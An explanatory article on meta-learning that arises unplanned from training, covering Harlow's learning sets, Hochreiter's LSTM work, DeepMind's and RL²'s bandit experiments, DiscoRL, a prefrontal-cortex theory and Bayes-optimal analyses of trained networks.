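# Learning to learn as an unplanned result of training: evidence from game-playing AI and language models, and how developers detect it

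## What learning to learn means, and when it counts as unplanned

Learning to learn, or meta-learning, means getting better at learning new tasks by training on many others. People, for example, usually learn a fourth foreign language faster than their first. Some artificial neural networks also learn to learn, including some that their designers trained only to score well in games or to predict the next word of a text. Nobody programmed a procedure for learning new tasks into these networks, yet they improve at unfamiliar tasks as they work on them. Researchers disagree about how surprising this is.

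In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained agents on a simple picture-choosing game. Two unfamiliar photographs appeared side by side on a simulated screen. Picking one earned a point, and picking the other lost a point. The rewarded photograph stayed the same for up to ten turns, while the two swapped sides at random. The researchers then switched off all further training and tested the agents on photographs they had not seen in training. On the first turn with a new pair, an agent could only guess. From the second turn on, the agents that had mastered the game picked the rewarded photograph every time, whichever one they had tried first. The network's stored settings did not change between the two turns, so the improvement must have come from somewhere else.

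### Weights, activations and memory

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into probabilities for its next action. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one self-contained run at a task, such as ten turns with one pair of photographs.

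In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes the policy using weights and activations. Weights are the strengths of the network's connections. Training changes them a little at a time, typically over thousands of episodes or more, and they then stay fixed. Activations are the temporary values the network computes from each input. In the simplest networks, activations vanish after every decision, so with fixed weights the same input always leads to the same response. Two other designs let past events alter behaviour without any change to the weights. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, so the last action and its reward can influence the next choice. A transformer, the design behind present-day language models, works from a stretch of recent input called its context, which can hold a record of many earlier steps.

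The standard toy problem for all this is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each of two arms pays out 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise 0. The player doesn't know the probabilities and has a limited number of pulls, so every pull spent testing the arms is a pull not spent on the one that looks better. Researchers score the player by regret, the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm:

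$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the better arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled at step $t$. Suppose one arm pays 80% of the time and the other 30%. Every pull of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret. A player who chooses at random for 100 pulls ends with a regret of about 25. A player who tries each arm five times and then stays with the one that paid more often ends at 2.5, provided that was the better arm. Regret climbs in a straight line when the player isn't learning and flattens out once the player has found the better arm.

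An agent like the one in the photograph game learns through two processes. The outer learning process is the designers' training algorithm. It draws a task at random from a task distribution (the range of training tasks, with their probabilities), runs an episode, and adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all episodes. The inner learning process is the adaptation that the trained network carries out in its activations or context while its weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues wiped the network's recurrent memory at the start of every episode, so it couldn't carry information about one pair of photographs over to the next. Its method for dealing with pairs of photographs did carry over, through the weights. Experimenters can separate the two processes by testing with frozen weights, which they hold constant so that any improvement during the test must come from the inner process.

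In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), the outer process trains an agent by reward on many related tasks so that it adapts within each new one. In language models, learning within a task is usually called in-context learning. The model gets better at the task by using information in its input, such as a few worked examples, while its weights stay the same. When that information is the model's own record of actions and rewards, this is called in-context reinforcement learning.

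### From monkeys to recurrent networks

The photograph game is adapted from an experiment on monkeys that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. Harlow put two different objects in front of a monkey, one covering food and the other covering an empty well, and let it choose one. He then hid the objects, shuffled their positions at random and let the monkey choose again. After a set number of trials, he brought out two new objects. Each pair of objects was one problem, and there were 344 problems in all, according to Medin (1972). The monkey could only guess on the first trial of each problem, so the second trial was the first that could show learning. The monkeys got the second trial right 52% of the time on the first eight problems, barely better than chance, and more than 90% of the time on the last 112.

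Harlow called what the monkeys had acquired a learning set. Thomas (2012), in *Learning set formation and conceptualization*, quotes his definition: "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters". The end of the definition limits the claim to familiar kinds of problem. A monkey trained on 300 pairs of objects learns new pairs quickly, but Harlow's figures give no reason to expect it to learn mazes quickly. The general idea was older than Harlow. Psychologists had discussed it since the 1890s under names such as "transfer of training", and Gregory Bateson was writing about "deutero-learning" in 1942. Harlow contributed a procedure and a way of measuring the effect.

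Computer scientists arrived at much the same measure. Wang and colleagues use a definition from Thrun and Pratt's *Learning to Learn* (1998), under which a learner meta-learns if it improves at each new task faster, on average, than it did at past tasks. An ordinary learning program does not meet this definition. Vilalta and Drissi point out that such a program, run again on the same data, produces the same hypothesis as before, however badly that hypothesis did, because no knowledge passes from one task to another. For agents trained by reward, Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, describes learning as a rise in the policy's expected reward over time and learning to learn as an acceleration of that rise.

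None of these definitions specifies a mechanism. A network could satisfy them through task identification, which means recognising a familiar task and applying a stored solution, or by working out a solution it had never stored. As long as the test tasks resemble the training tasks, both look like fast learning in the network's behaviour.

Researchers had shown by 1990 that a recurrent network with fixed weights can learn in its activations, but they still needed a way to find the right weights. Earlier attempts used genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate networks and need far too much computation for large networks. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) instead used gradient descent, the standard method of moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

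Their training was supervised, so the network received correct answers rather than rewards. Each training sequence came from one hidden function $f$. At step $j$ the network received an input $x(j)$ and the correct answer to the previous step, $f(x(j-1))$, and had to output $f(x(j))$. The one-step delay gave the network past examples to learn the function from without letting it copy the current answer. Because the function changed from one sequence to the next and errors counted at every step, the network could reach a low total error only by working out each new function quickly from the examples so far.

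It worked, but not with every network. On 14 simple logical functions of two true-or-false inputs, the older recurrent designs failed. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is a recurrent network built to hold information over many steps, succeeded. Once trained, it needed about six examples to learn a function, and its error jumped whenever the function changed and fell again within a few steps. A larger LSTM with 5,373 weights learned quadratic functions of two variables from 35 examples each, although nobody had programmed a method for fitting quadratics into it. Hochreiter and colleagues write that it could then approximate any quadratic function. That slightly overstates the result, because the coefficients all lay between −1 and 1, the outputs lay between 0.2 and 0.8, and the mean squared error on an example could still reach 0.02 after the 35 examples, equivalent to a miss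 of about 0.14 on the output scale.

The number of examples per function in the outer process also affected how the inner process learned. For a family of S-shaped functions, Hochreiter and colleagues trained one network on 64 examples per function and another on 1,000. The first needed 10 examples to learn a new function, while the second needed 50 but ended up somewhat more accurate. In a long sequence, the first few errors make up a small part of the total, so training puts less pressure on the network to learn quickly.

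Wang and colleagues later carried this set-up over from correct answers to rewards.

### Unintended, unwritten, unforecast

"Unplanned" can mean at least three things, and a network's ability to learn can be unplanned in one sense but planned in another.

An ability is unintended if the designers were aiming at something else. The usual candidate is in-context learning in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text. What designers intended before training is often hard to establish, because they publish their papers after seeing the results.

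An ability is unwritten if the designers wanted the effect but left the procedure to training. Hochreiter and colleagues provide a clear example. They hypothesised that gradient descent could derive a learning algorithm from random starting weights, arranged the data to produce one, and succeeded. The photograph game also qualifies, since Wang and colleagues say they "anticipated" the pattern of a single guess followed by correct choices. They say so in the paper that reports the result, so the claim deserves somewhat less weight. Being unwritten is an easy condition to meet, since nobody writes the procedure a network uses to recognise cats either.

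An ability is unforecast if the designers did not predict when it would appear or how strong it would be. Kirsch's thesis is a good example because it suggests that even an ability the designer wants can be unforecast. He trained transformers in the hope of getting general-purpose learners, and found what he describes as phase transitions, in which the models went from memorising to identifying tasks to learning in general. He presents the transitions as a discovery, so he presumably had not predicted where they would occur.

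Some writers use "emergent" for abilities that developers did not train for, and others use it for abilities that appeared at a scale or stage where no one had predicted them. Only the first meaning is the same as "unintended".

An ability can also be unplanned in all three ways and still follow from standard theory. A bridge can sway in a way that nobody on the design team wanted or foresaw, but that any textbook on resonance explains. Part of the dispute over how surprising these systems are comes from confusing what the designers expected with what they could have worked out.

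### DiscoRL, a discovery that researchers set out to make

DiscoRL, a project at Google DeepMind, shows that a learning rule can be planned even if no person wrote it. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, set out to have a machine discover a reinforcement-learning rule, the part of the training algorithm that determines how experience changes an agent's weights. People normally devise such rules by hand, through much trial and error. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts such as the value function, an estimate of future reward.

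The 2025 project uses a second neural network, called the meta-network, instead of a hand-written rule. The meta-network takes an agent's predictions and rewards and computes targets, and the agent's weights are then changed to bring it closer to those targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the rule is random at first. A large population of agents then trains under this shared rule, each in its own environment. The researchers estimate how well the agents perform, calculate a change to the meta-network that should make agents trained under it perform better, apply the change and repeat. The agents also make some extra predictions that have no assigned meaning, so a use for them can emerge during this process.

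Oh and colleagues first ran this on a standard set of 57 Atari games and called the resulting rule Disco57. They then used the rule to train agents in ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments that were not used to discover it. Adding those collections to the discovery set produced a second rule, Disco103, and they tested both rules on three more games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing rules on several demanding benchmarks, and that the discovered rule improved as they added more environments and more varied ones. They also found that the extra predictions identified upcoming events such as large rewards.

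Unlike in the photograph game, an agent that trains under Disco57 learns by changing its own weights, and only the meta-network's weights stay frozen. DiscoRL is therefore learning to learn in Thrun and Pratt's sense, but it does not give its agents an inner learning process that works in activations alone.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, report that meta-learning algorithms from data, as DiscoRL does, is growing in popularity. They also report a severe lack of comparison between the methods. Researchers who use these methods intend to learn the rules from data instead of writing them by hand. DiscoRL's researchers also didn't forecast some of their rule's content, since nobody chose what the extra predictions would track. But they set out to produce a learning rule, so getting one was planned.

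## How training by reward produced a second learning process

DiscoRL needed a meta-network and a way to calculate how to improve it. In 2016, Wang and colleagues had used a much simpler setup. They trained a standard recurrent network with an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave the network its last action and reward as inputs, and changed the task after every episode. The trained network had an inner learning process that could behave quite differently from the algorithm that trained it.

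### From one pull to the next

Their simplest experiment used the two-armed bandit. At the start of each episode, the computer draws a payout probability for each arm and resets the network's memory. The network picks an arm. It then receives three pieces of information: which arm it pulled, what the arm paid, and how many pulls have gone by. It picks again, and so on for 100 pulls. Nothing in the input identifies the better arm, so the network can find it only from the record of its own choices and rewards. In general, the action at step $t$ depends on the whole history of the episode,

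$$H_t = \{x_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, x_t\}$$

where $x$ is what the agent observes, $a$ its action and $r$ the reward. (A bandit offers nothing to look at, so there $x$ drops out.)

The outer process was an algorithm called advantage actor-critic. Besides choosing an action, the network outputs an estimate $V_t$ of the reward still to come. The algorithm compares this estimate with $R_t$, the reward that actually followed, and changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

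$$(R_t - V_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action it took. If an action turned out better than estimated, the change makes it more likely after a similar history, and if it turned out worse, less likely. The algorithm also traces each choice back through the memory. If something the network stored on pull 3 influenced its choice on pull 20, the weights that controlled the storing change too. Over many episodes this shapes what the network remembers and how it uses it, although no term in the formula refers to learning within an episode.

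Early in training, the algorithm also gave the network a small bonus for varying its choices, to keep it from settling on one arm too soon. Wang and colleagues reduced this bonus to zero by the end of the bandit training. After that, the network could benefit from trying an uncertain arm only if doing so led to reward.

### Results on the two-armed bandit

The network had only 48 memory units. The researchers drew the two arms' payout probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained the network for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights by setting the outer learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new episodes.

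Wang and colleagues compared the network with three human-designed procedures for such problems. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each arm, draws one rate at random from each range, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's average payout so far, with larger bonuses for arms the player has tried less often. Gittins indices score each arm on both what a pull might pay and what it might reveal. The network ended with less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than Gittins indices.

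When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs and changed nothing else, performance dropped to chance, which in this set-up is about 17 points of regret per episode. They had expected the drop, since a network that cannot tell whether a pull was rewarded has nothing to learn from during the episode. But the result confirms that the improvement depends on the rewards within the episode and not on a general habit stored in the weights.

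The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method typically performs. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 100 randomly chosen settings of the learning rate and the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. The published curves average the best five. They picked those five using half of the test episodes and plotted the other half, so the curves do not simply reflect lucky episodes. But the curves show performance with good settings, and a single run with arbitrary settings might have done much worse.

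### Shortcuts that match the training tasks

A general-purpose bandit procedure could have produced these results. To test whether training had produced something more specialised, Wang and colleagues made the two arms' payout probabilities add up to 1. If the left arm pays out 90% of the time, the right arm pays out 10%. An unrewarded pull on the left arm is therefore evidence that the right arm pays out more often. Standard Thompson sampling and UCB don't use this information.

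On linked problems, networks trained on linked arms used the link and did about as well as Gittins indices and better than networks trained on independent arms. On independent arms, they did worse than the networks trained there, presumably because they treated a loss on one arm as evidence for the other. This strategy did carry over to other linked problems. Networks trained on easy pairs (90% and 10%) or medium pairs (75% and 25%) also did well on hard pairs (60% and 40%), but training only on hard pairs transferred poorly to easier ones.

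In a further experiment, the network had to choose among eleven arms and give up immediate reward to get information. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1, and the location of the 5 changed every episode. The eleventh arm paid at most 1, but the exact amount showed where the 5 was. A payout of 0.2, for instance, meant arm two. An episode lasted five pulls. On the first pull, the eleventh arm has the lowest average payout, 0.55 against 1.4 for any other. But a player who starts there can collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. A player who tries the other ten arms one by one and stays with the 5 after finding it averages 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then went straight to the 5.

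The inner process could also differ in kind from the outer one. Researchers distinguish model-free learning, which strengthens whatever actions came before a reward, from model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. The outer process, actor-critic, is model-free. Wang and colleagues tested their network on the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to tell the two kinds of learning apart in people and animals. The player chooses between two actions, one of which leads to place A 75% of the time and to place B otherwise, while the other does the reverse. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and the place with the higher chance changes between episodes.

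A reward after an unlikely transition helps distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose the player picks the action that usually leads to A, but lands in B and receives a reward. A model-free learner tends to repeat that action, whereas a learner that uses the transition probabilities switches to the other one, which is more likely to lead back to B. The trained network behaved like the second kind of learner.

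Wang and colleagues call this effect surprising on the usual interpretation, but they warn against that interpretation. A model-free learner can produce the same pattern if its memory represents the situation suitably, for example by tracking which place currently gives rewards, and they suspected their network worked this way. So the experiment shows that the inner process behaved differently from the outer algorithm, but it doesn't show whether the network looked ahead.

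### RL²

While Wang and colleagues were finishing their work, a group at UC Berkeley and OpenAI published a very similar method. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) set out to represent a fast reinforcement-learning algorithm as a recurrent network rather than design it by hand. A slow, general-purpose algorithm would find the network's weights, and the network's activations would hold the fast algorithm's working state.

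In RL², an agent plays several episodes of the same task in a row, and its memory resets only when a new task begins. The outer training process maximises the total reward over the whole series, so the agent can get a higher total by exploring in the first episode if that makes the later ones better. Besides its last action and reward, the network receives a signal that marks the end of each episode.

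Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms and on small random worlds with ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps. In these worlds, each action leads to another state with some probability. Researchers call such problems tabular because a table can list all the probabilities. The table below gives the average total reward in some of the settings for the method and for the best hand-designed alternative they tried.

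| Task | Random choice | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Tabular world, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Tabular world, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

RL² compared best with the hand-designed methods on short runs and fell behind them on longer ones. Most of those methods come with guarantees about the long run, which leaves some room to beat them over a few pulls. In ten episodes of a tabular world, no learner can gather enough data to estimate all 140 unknown quantities, and Duan and colleagues think their network learned to stop exploring sooner than the hand-designed methods did.

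To find out why RL² fell behind the Gittins method on 50 arms and 500 pulls, the researchers trained the same kind of network by supervised learning to copy that method's choices. The network then matched the Gittins method's score, so it could carry out a better procedure than training by reward had found. Training that rewards learning may still settle on a mediocre way to learn.

In their last test, Duan and colleagues used a maze that the agent saw from the inside, as a stream of images. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a target and lost 0.04 for every step. It trained on 1,000 combinations of layout and target position, with two episodes in each, and was tested on 1,000 new ones. In small mazes, it took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and the second route was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. In mazes larger than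 those used in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8, and the second route was no longer than the first in 71.4% of mazes. Some agents forgot where the target was and searched again. Like the bandit results in the DeepMind study, these figures come from a good run. Duan and colleagues report their best one, and the random starting weights made a large difference.

### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

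Several of the DeepMind researchers were neuroscientists, and they thought the brain might have a similar arrangement. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and most of their earlier co-authors proposed that one learning system in the brain trains another.

According to the standard theory, the chemical messenger dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. This signal strengthens or weakens connections between neurons, much as the outer process changes weights. Two sets of findings do not fit this theory well. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, track recent choices and rewards and the value of each option, as if that region ran its own reinforcement-learning procedure. Dopamine signals also sometimes reflect knowledge of how a task works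 that simple associations between actions and rewards would not provide.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson argue that a second learning procedure will develop in the activity of the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures it connects to. They assume that these regions work as a recurrent network that receives information about recent actions and rewards, that dopamine adjusts the network's connections by a model-free procedure, and that animals face a series of related tasks. Dopamine would then mainly drive slow learning over many tasks, while the prefrontal cortex handled fast learning within each one.

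Researchers tested the idea by training networks on six tasks from published experiments, then freezing the weights and comparing the networks' behaviour with that of animals or people. In one task, the payout probabilities were sometimes stable and sometimes changed quickly. People learn faster from each result in the changeable periods, and so did the network. About 37% of its units tracked how changeable the task was. The outer learning rate, which scaled changes to the weights during training, was 0.00005, while the network's behaviour implied learning rates thousands of times larger. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the inner one scales changes to an estimate of payout, but the gap strongly suggests that the inner process is not a continuation of the outer one.

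Another simulation dealt with dopamine signals that seem to reflect more than the rewards an animal has directly experienced. Monkeys looked at one of two targets, only one of which brought juice, and from time to time the targets swapped roles. Once a monkey had discovered a swap from one target, its dopamine response to the other changed too, before it had tried that target again. The artificial network's prediction errors changed in the same way, because the recurrent network supplies the expected reward from which the error is calculated, so whatever it has learned about the task also affects the error. In the two-step task, the network's prediction errors also closely matched those of a model-based planner ($r^2 = 0.89$), and the part of a model-free learner's errors that was independent of the planner's explained practically none of their variation. A closer analysis of the choices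 ruled out one of the model-free explanations for the behaviour.

The simulation that most clearly separates the new theory from the old one is based on an experiment in which rats chose between a lever with a small, certain reward and one with a large, risky reward. When experimenters blocked the dopamine signal as a lever delivered a reward, the rats came to choose that lever less. The standard theory attributes this to a change in the connections between neurons. Wang and Kurth-Nelson gave a modified network the prediction error as an input instead of the reward, then altered that input during the test. The network's preference shifted as the rats' had, even though its weights could not change.

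These are all computer simulations of other people's experiments, and their results match the original findings only qualitatively. They show that the proposed mechanism can produce those findings, but not that brains use it. The theory can be tested further. If it is right, disrupting dopamine while an animal is first trained should interfere with the development of model-based behaviour, and inactivating the prefrontal cortex should remove the model-based component from dopamine signals.

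### "Out of thin air"

Wang and colleagues write in the 2016 paper that the inner process "emerges naturally" from the set-up and that nobody specially engineered it. Matt Botvinick, a co-author of both papers and then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, recalled in episode #106 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2020) that the group had started with one learning algorithm and another had emerged "out of thin air". He said this seemed almost magical to them when they first realised what was happening, and contrasted it with meta-learning methods that somebody has to engineer.

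The 2016 paper looks much more deliberate. Wang and colleagues present their work as an extension of Hochreiter's method and call the reward input critical. They chose families of related tasks for this purpose. Earlier in 2016, Botvinick had co-written a paper with "meta-learning" in its title, about networks with a separate memory store, so at least part of the group was already pursuing the subject deliberately.

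Both accounts could be true. Botvinick may have been remembering a moment before the published experiments, when agents trained for something else turned out to learn within an episode, and the group may then have designed the experiments to study what they had noticed. But he was speaking about four years later, and his recollection was inexact on at least one checkable point. He said that reinforcement learning had shaped the memory in the earlier paper too, but the 2016 paper lists that work among the supervised methods. His account is decent evidence that the effect surprised the group at some stage, but weak evidence that the experiments in the 2016 paper produced it by accident.

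The 2016 paper itself contains a better candidate for an unintended case. Piotr Mirowski and colleagues had trained agents to find a goal in a maze whose layout stayed the same while the goal moved every episode. A trained agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time in an episode and about 30 on later visits. An agent without memory did not speed up. Mirowski's group had not described this as meta-learning, but Wang and colleagues later reinterpreted it that way. A designer who moves the goal every episode and gives the agent a memory presumably wants it to remember where the goal is, but nobody seems to have intended the agent to develop a learning algorithm. Whether it did depends partly on whether remembering a location counts as one.

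The second learning process in RL² was intended, since Duan and colleagues stated it as their goal and then achieved it. Another group arrived at nearly the same method at the same time, which suggests that anyone who knew the earlier work could have produced the effect. Neither group wrote the learning procedure itself or predicted all of its properties. Duan and colleagues, for example, were surprised by how far their network outperformed the other methods over a few episodes.

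Botvinick's claim in the interview that the effect is unavoidable is stronger than his own group's results support. He said that given a system with memory, training by reward and a series of related tasks, "you can't stop it". His list leaves out the reward input, without which the bandit network performed at chance. Even with all the conditions in place, many training runs fell short. In the photograph game, 43% of runs reached top performance with the better of two network designs and the best settings, and 26% did with the other. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson repeated the game in 2018 with 50 networks, 28% reached top performance. Some of the failures may reflect the difficulty of the visual part of the game, but a developer who sees inner learning in one training run, or sees none, cannot conclude that the next run will be the same. Later researchers have tested the conditions by removing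 them one at a time.

Some AI-safety researchers took the interview as a sign that ordinary training could easily produce learned optimisers, which are networks that themselves search for solutions according to some objective. Others objected that the result was basic reinforcement-learning theory and should have surprised no one.

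## Why an agent unsure of its task is rewarded for learning

Whether the 2016 result was surprising depends on what theory predicts for an agent that cannot see which task it faces. In chess, both players see the whole board, and the best move depends only on the current position, apart from a few rules about castling and repetition. Reinforcement-learning theory calls such a task fully observable, and an agent can perform it perfectly without remembering anything. A task is partially observable if the agent cannot see something that affects the outcome, such as the payout rates in a bandit.

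Baisero's university lecture slides, *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*, give the example of a small maze with a good exit and a bad one. The colour of a beacon elsewhere in the maze identifies the good exit. If an agent without memory reaches an exit when the beacon is out of sight, it can only guess whether the exit is the good one. The best policy therefore has to depend on the agent's history as well as on what it sees now.

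An agent can always ignore its memory, so having one never lowers the best score a policy can reach. Memory raises that score whenever something the agent saw earlier changes which action is best now. If the left arm of a bandit were better in every episode, or if a light came on above the better arm, remembering past rewards would not help the agent.

### Two pulls

The gain from learning is easy to calculate for a two-armed bandit with two pulls per episode, where each arm's payout probability is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An untried arm wins half the time on average, so a player who ignores the first result averages 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 win per episode.

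The first result is informative, though. An arm with payout probability $p$ wins once with probability $p$ and twice in a row with probability $p^2$. Averaging over all values of $p$ gives

$$P(\text{second win} \mid \text{first win}) = \frac{\int_0^1 p^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

By the same reasoning, an arm that has just lost wins the next time with probability 1/3. The other arm is still at 1/2. The player should therefore stay after a win and switch after a loss, which earns

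$$\frac{1}{2} + \left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{7}{12} = \frac{13}{12}$$

No policy can do better without knowing the payout rates. A player who knew the better arm from the start would earn 4/3.

The same arithmetic covers every policy in between. Let $s_W$ be the probability of repeating an arm after a win and $s_L$ the probability of repeating it after a loss. The average reward per episode is then

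$$J = 1 + \frac{s_W - s_L}{12}$$

A training algorithm that increases $J$ will push $s_W$ up and $s_L$ down. Although $J$ counts only reward, the policy that maximises it learns from the first pull. A network that cannot tell a win from a loss has $s_W = s_L$, so its $J$ stays at 1. This is why the DeepMind bandit network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed its reward input.

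If the two payout probabilities add up to 1, as in DeepMind's linked bandits, the other arm's chance of winning after a loss rises to 2/3. Staying after a win and switching after a loss then earns 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6. The 12 in the formula becomes a 6, so training pushes twice as hard towards the same rule.

Even then, the advantage is small compared with the effect of luck in a single episode, where the total can be anything from 0 to 2, so the training algorithm needs many episodes to detect it. In a real network, $s_W$ and $s_L$ also depend on thousands of weights, and the network must keep the result of the first pull in memory before it can use it.

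An agent can also earn more reward by exploring. Suppose one arm is known to win 52% of the time, and the other's win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With one pull left, the known arm is the better choice. With two pulls left, playing the known arm twice earns 1.04 on average. Trying the unknown arm first, and returning to the known one only after a loss, earns 1/2 + 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · 0.52, or about 1.09. The first pull earns 0.02 less on average, but its result helps the agent choose the next arm, which raises the average for the second pull from 0.52 to about 0.59.

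### How training data imitates Bayes' rule

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, generalise this argument to any range of tasks. They start with how training produces its data. The training program draws a task, $\theta$, and generates an episode from it. The network receives the episode but never $\theta$.

In 1,200 training episodes of the two-pull game that all open with the left arm, the first pull wins about 600 times. If the network pulls left again in those 600 episodes, it wins about 400 times, or two-thirds of the time, because an arm that has just won is more likely to be a good one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the same fraction. The training data already contains the right proportions, so a network that predicts or chooses as well as possible on that data will behave as if it had applied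 the rule, without anyone having to program it in.

For choosing actions, Ortega and colleagues give this formula:

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid \hat{a}o_{\le t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(a_{t+1} \mid \theta, ao_{\le t})\; P(\theta \mid \hat{a}o_{\le t})$$

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action $a_{t+1}$ next, given the record $ao_{\le t}$ of its past actions and observations (including rewards). The first factor on the right is the probability that an expert who knew the task was $\theta$ would take that action. The second factor is the posterior, the probability that the task is $\theta$ given the record. The sum runs over all possible tasks, so the agent mixes the experts' choices, weighting each by the posterior probability of that expert's task. The hat over $a$ means that the agent does not treat its own past actions as evidence about the task. For example, it learns which arm is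 better from the payout, not from the fact that it pulled the left arm.

After each step, the posterior changes according to

$$P(\theta \mid \hat{a}o_{\le t}) = \frac{P(o_t \mid \theta, ao_{<t}, a_t)\; P(\theta \mid \hat{a}o_{<t})}{\sum_{\theta'} P(o_t \mid \theta', ao_{<t}, a_t)\; P(\theta' \mid \hat{a}o_{<t})}$$

The numerator multiplies the old probability of task $\theta$ by the chance that this task would produce the latest observation. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before the first step, the posterior is the task distribution.

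An agent that follows these two formulas is doing Thompson sampling, one of the hand-designed methods that the DeepMind network had beaten. Thompson sampling learns, but it does not collect the most reward. After a win on the left arm in the two-pull game, the left arm is the better one with probability 2/3, so the agent repeats it with probability 2/3. After a loss, the agent repeats it with probability 1/3. With those values, the formula for $J$ gives 37/36, or about 1.03, compared with 1.08 for the best policy. Thompson sampling collects less because it sometimes picks the arm that the earlier result suggests is worse.

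The better standard for an agent trained on reward is the Bayes-optimal policy. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the episode, averaging over the tasks that remain plausible and assuming good choices later. That total includes the value of information, as in the example with the unknown arm. Ortega and colleagues also show that a Bayes-optimal policy can be learned from rewards alone, whereas their method for training a Thompson sampler requires the designer to supply the right action for every task as an example to copy.

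Neither kind of agent has to remember its whole history. To predict the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, an agent only needs to count heads and tails. After $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails, the best forecast for heads is $(n_H + 1)/(n_H + n_T + 2)$ if every bias was equally likely at the start. Heads-tails and tails-heads give the same counts, so they give the same forecast. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells to predict sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions. The points formed a grid much like the one that counting would produce.

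All of this describes the best possible result of training on a given task distribution. Ortega and colleagues assume that training finds this best result and call that "a very strong assumption". In practice, success depends on the network's size, the training method and the tasks. (They also argue that learning to learn can arise when all the data come from a single source.)

### Comparing trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents

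Researchers can test the theory's prediction on tasks simple enough to have a known best solution. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) chose 14 such tasks for *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting coin tosses or draws from a bell curve with an unknown centre. Four were two-armed bandits, including a 20-pull version of the game above, with each arm's payout rate drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The researchers trained LSTM networks on each task ten times from different random starting weights.

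The researchers first compared the behaviour of trained networks and Bayes-optimal agents over 500 episodes. For the prediction tasks, they gave a network and the Bayes-optimal predictor the same observations and measured how far apart their forecasts were. In the bandit tasks, several policies can be equally good, so they compared rewards instead. The trained networks were practically indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents on both measures. Different training runs behaved differently at first but ended up behaving alike.

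Behaviour alone cannot show how a network arrives at its choices, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the LSTM's internal states with those of the Bayes-optimal agent. They used a test from theoretical computer science in which one machine simulates another if every state of the second has a matching state in the first that leads to the same outputs. They trained a separate small network to translate the LSTM's memory into the Bayes-optimal agent's record of the evidence, and checked whether the translated states still produced the right forecasts or choices. They then repeated the test in the opposite direction.

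Translating the LSTM's states into those of the Bayes-optimal agent worked very well, but translating in the other direction sometimes failed. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTM keeps distinctions it doesn't need. For example, it may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent has a single state for both, which cannot be translated into two. Training doesn't penalise this redundancy.

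The match between states is weak evidence on its own. Even untrained networks often scored about as well on that part of the test, probably because a large recurrent network with random weights already represents almost every history differently. The agreement between outputs after translation is stronger evidence, because storing the past isn't enough to produce good choices.

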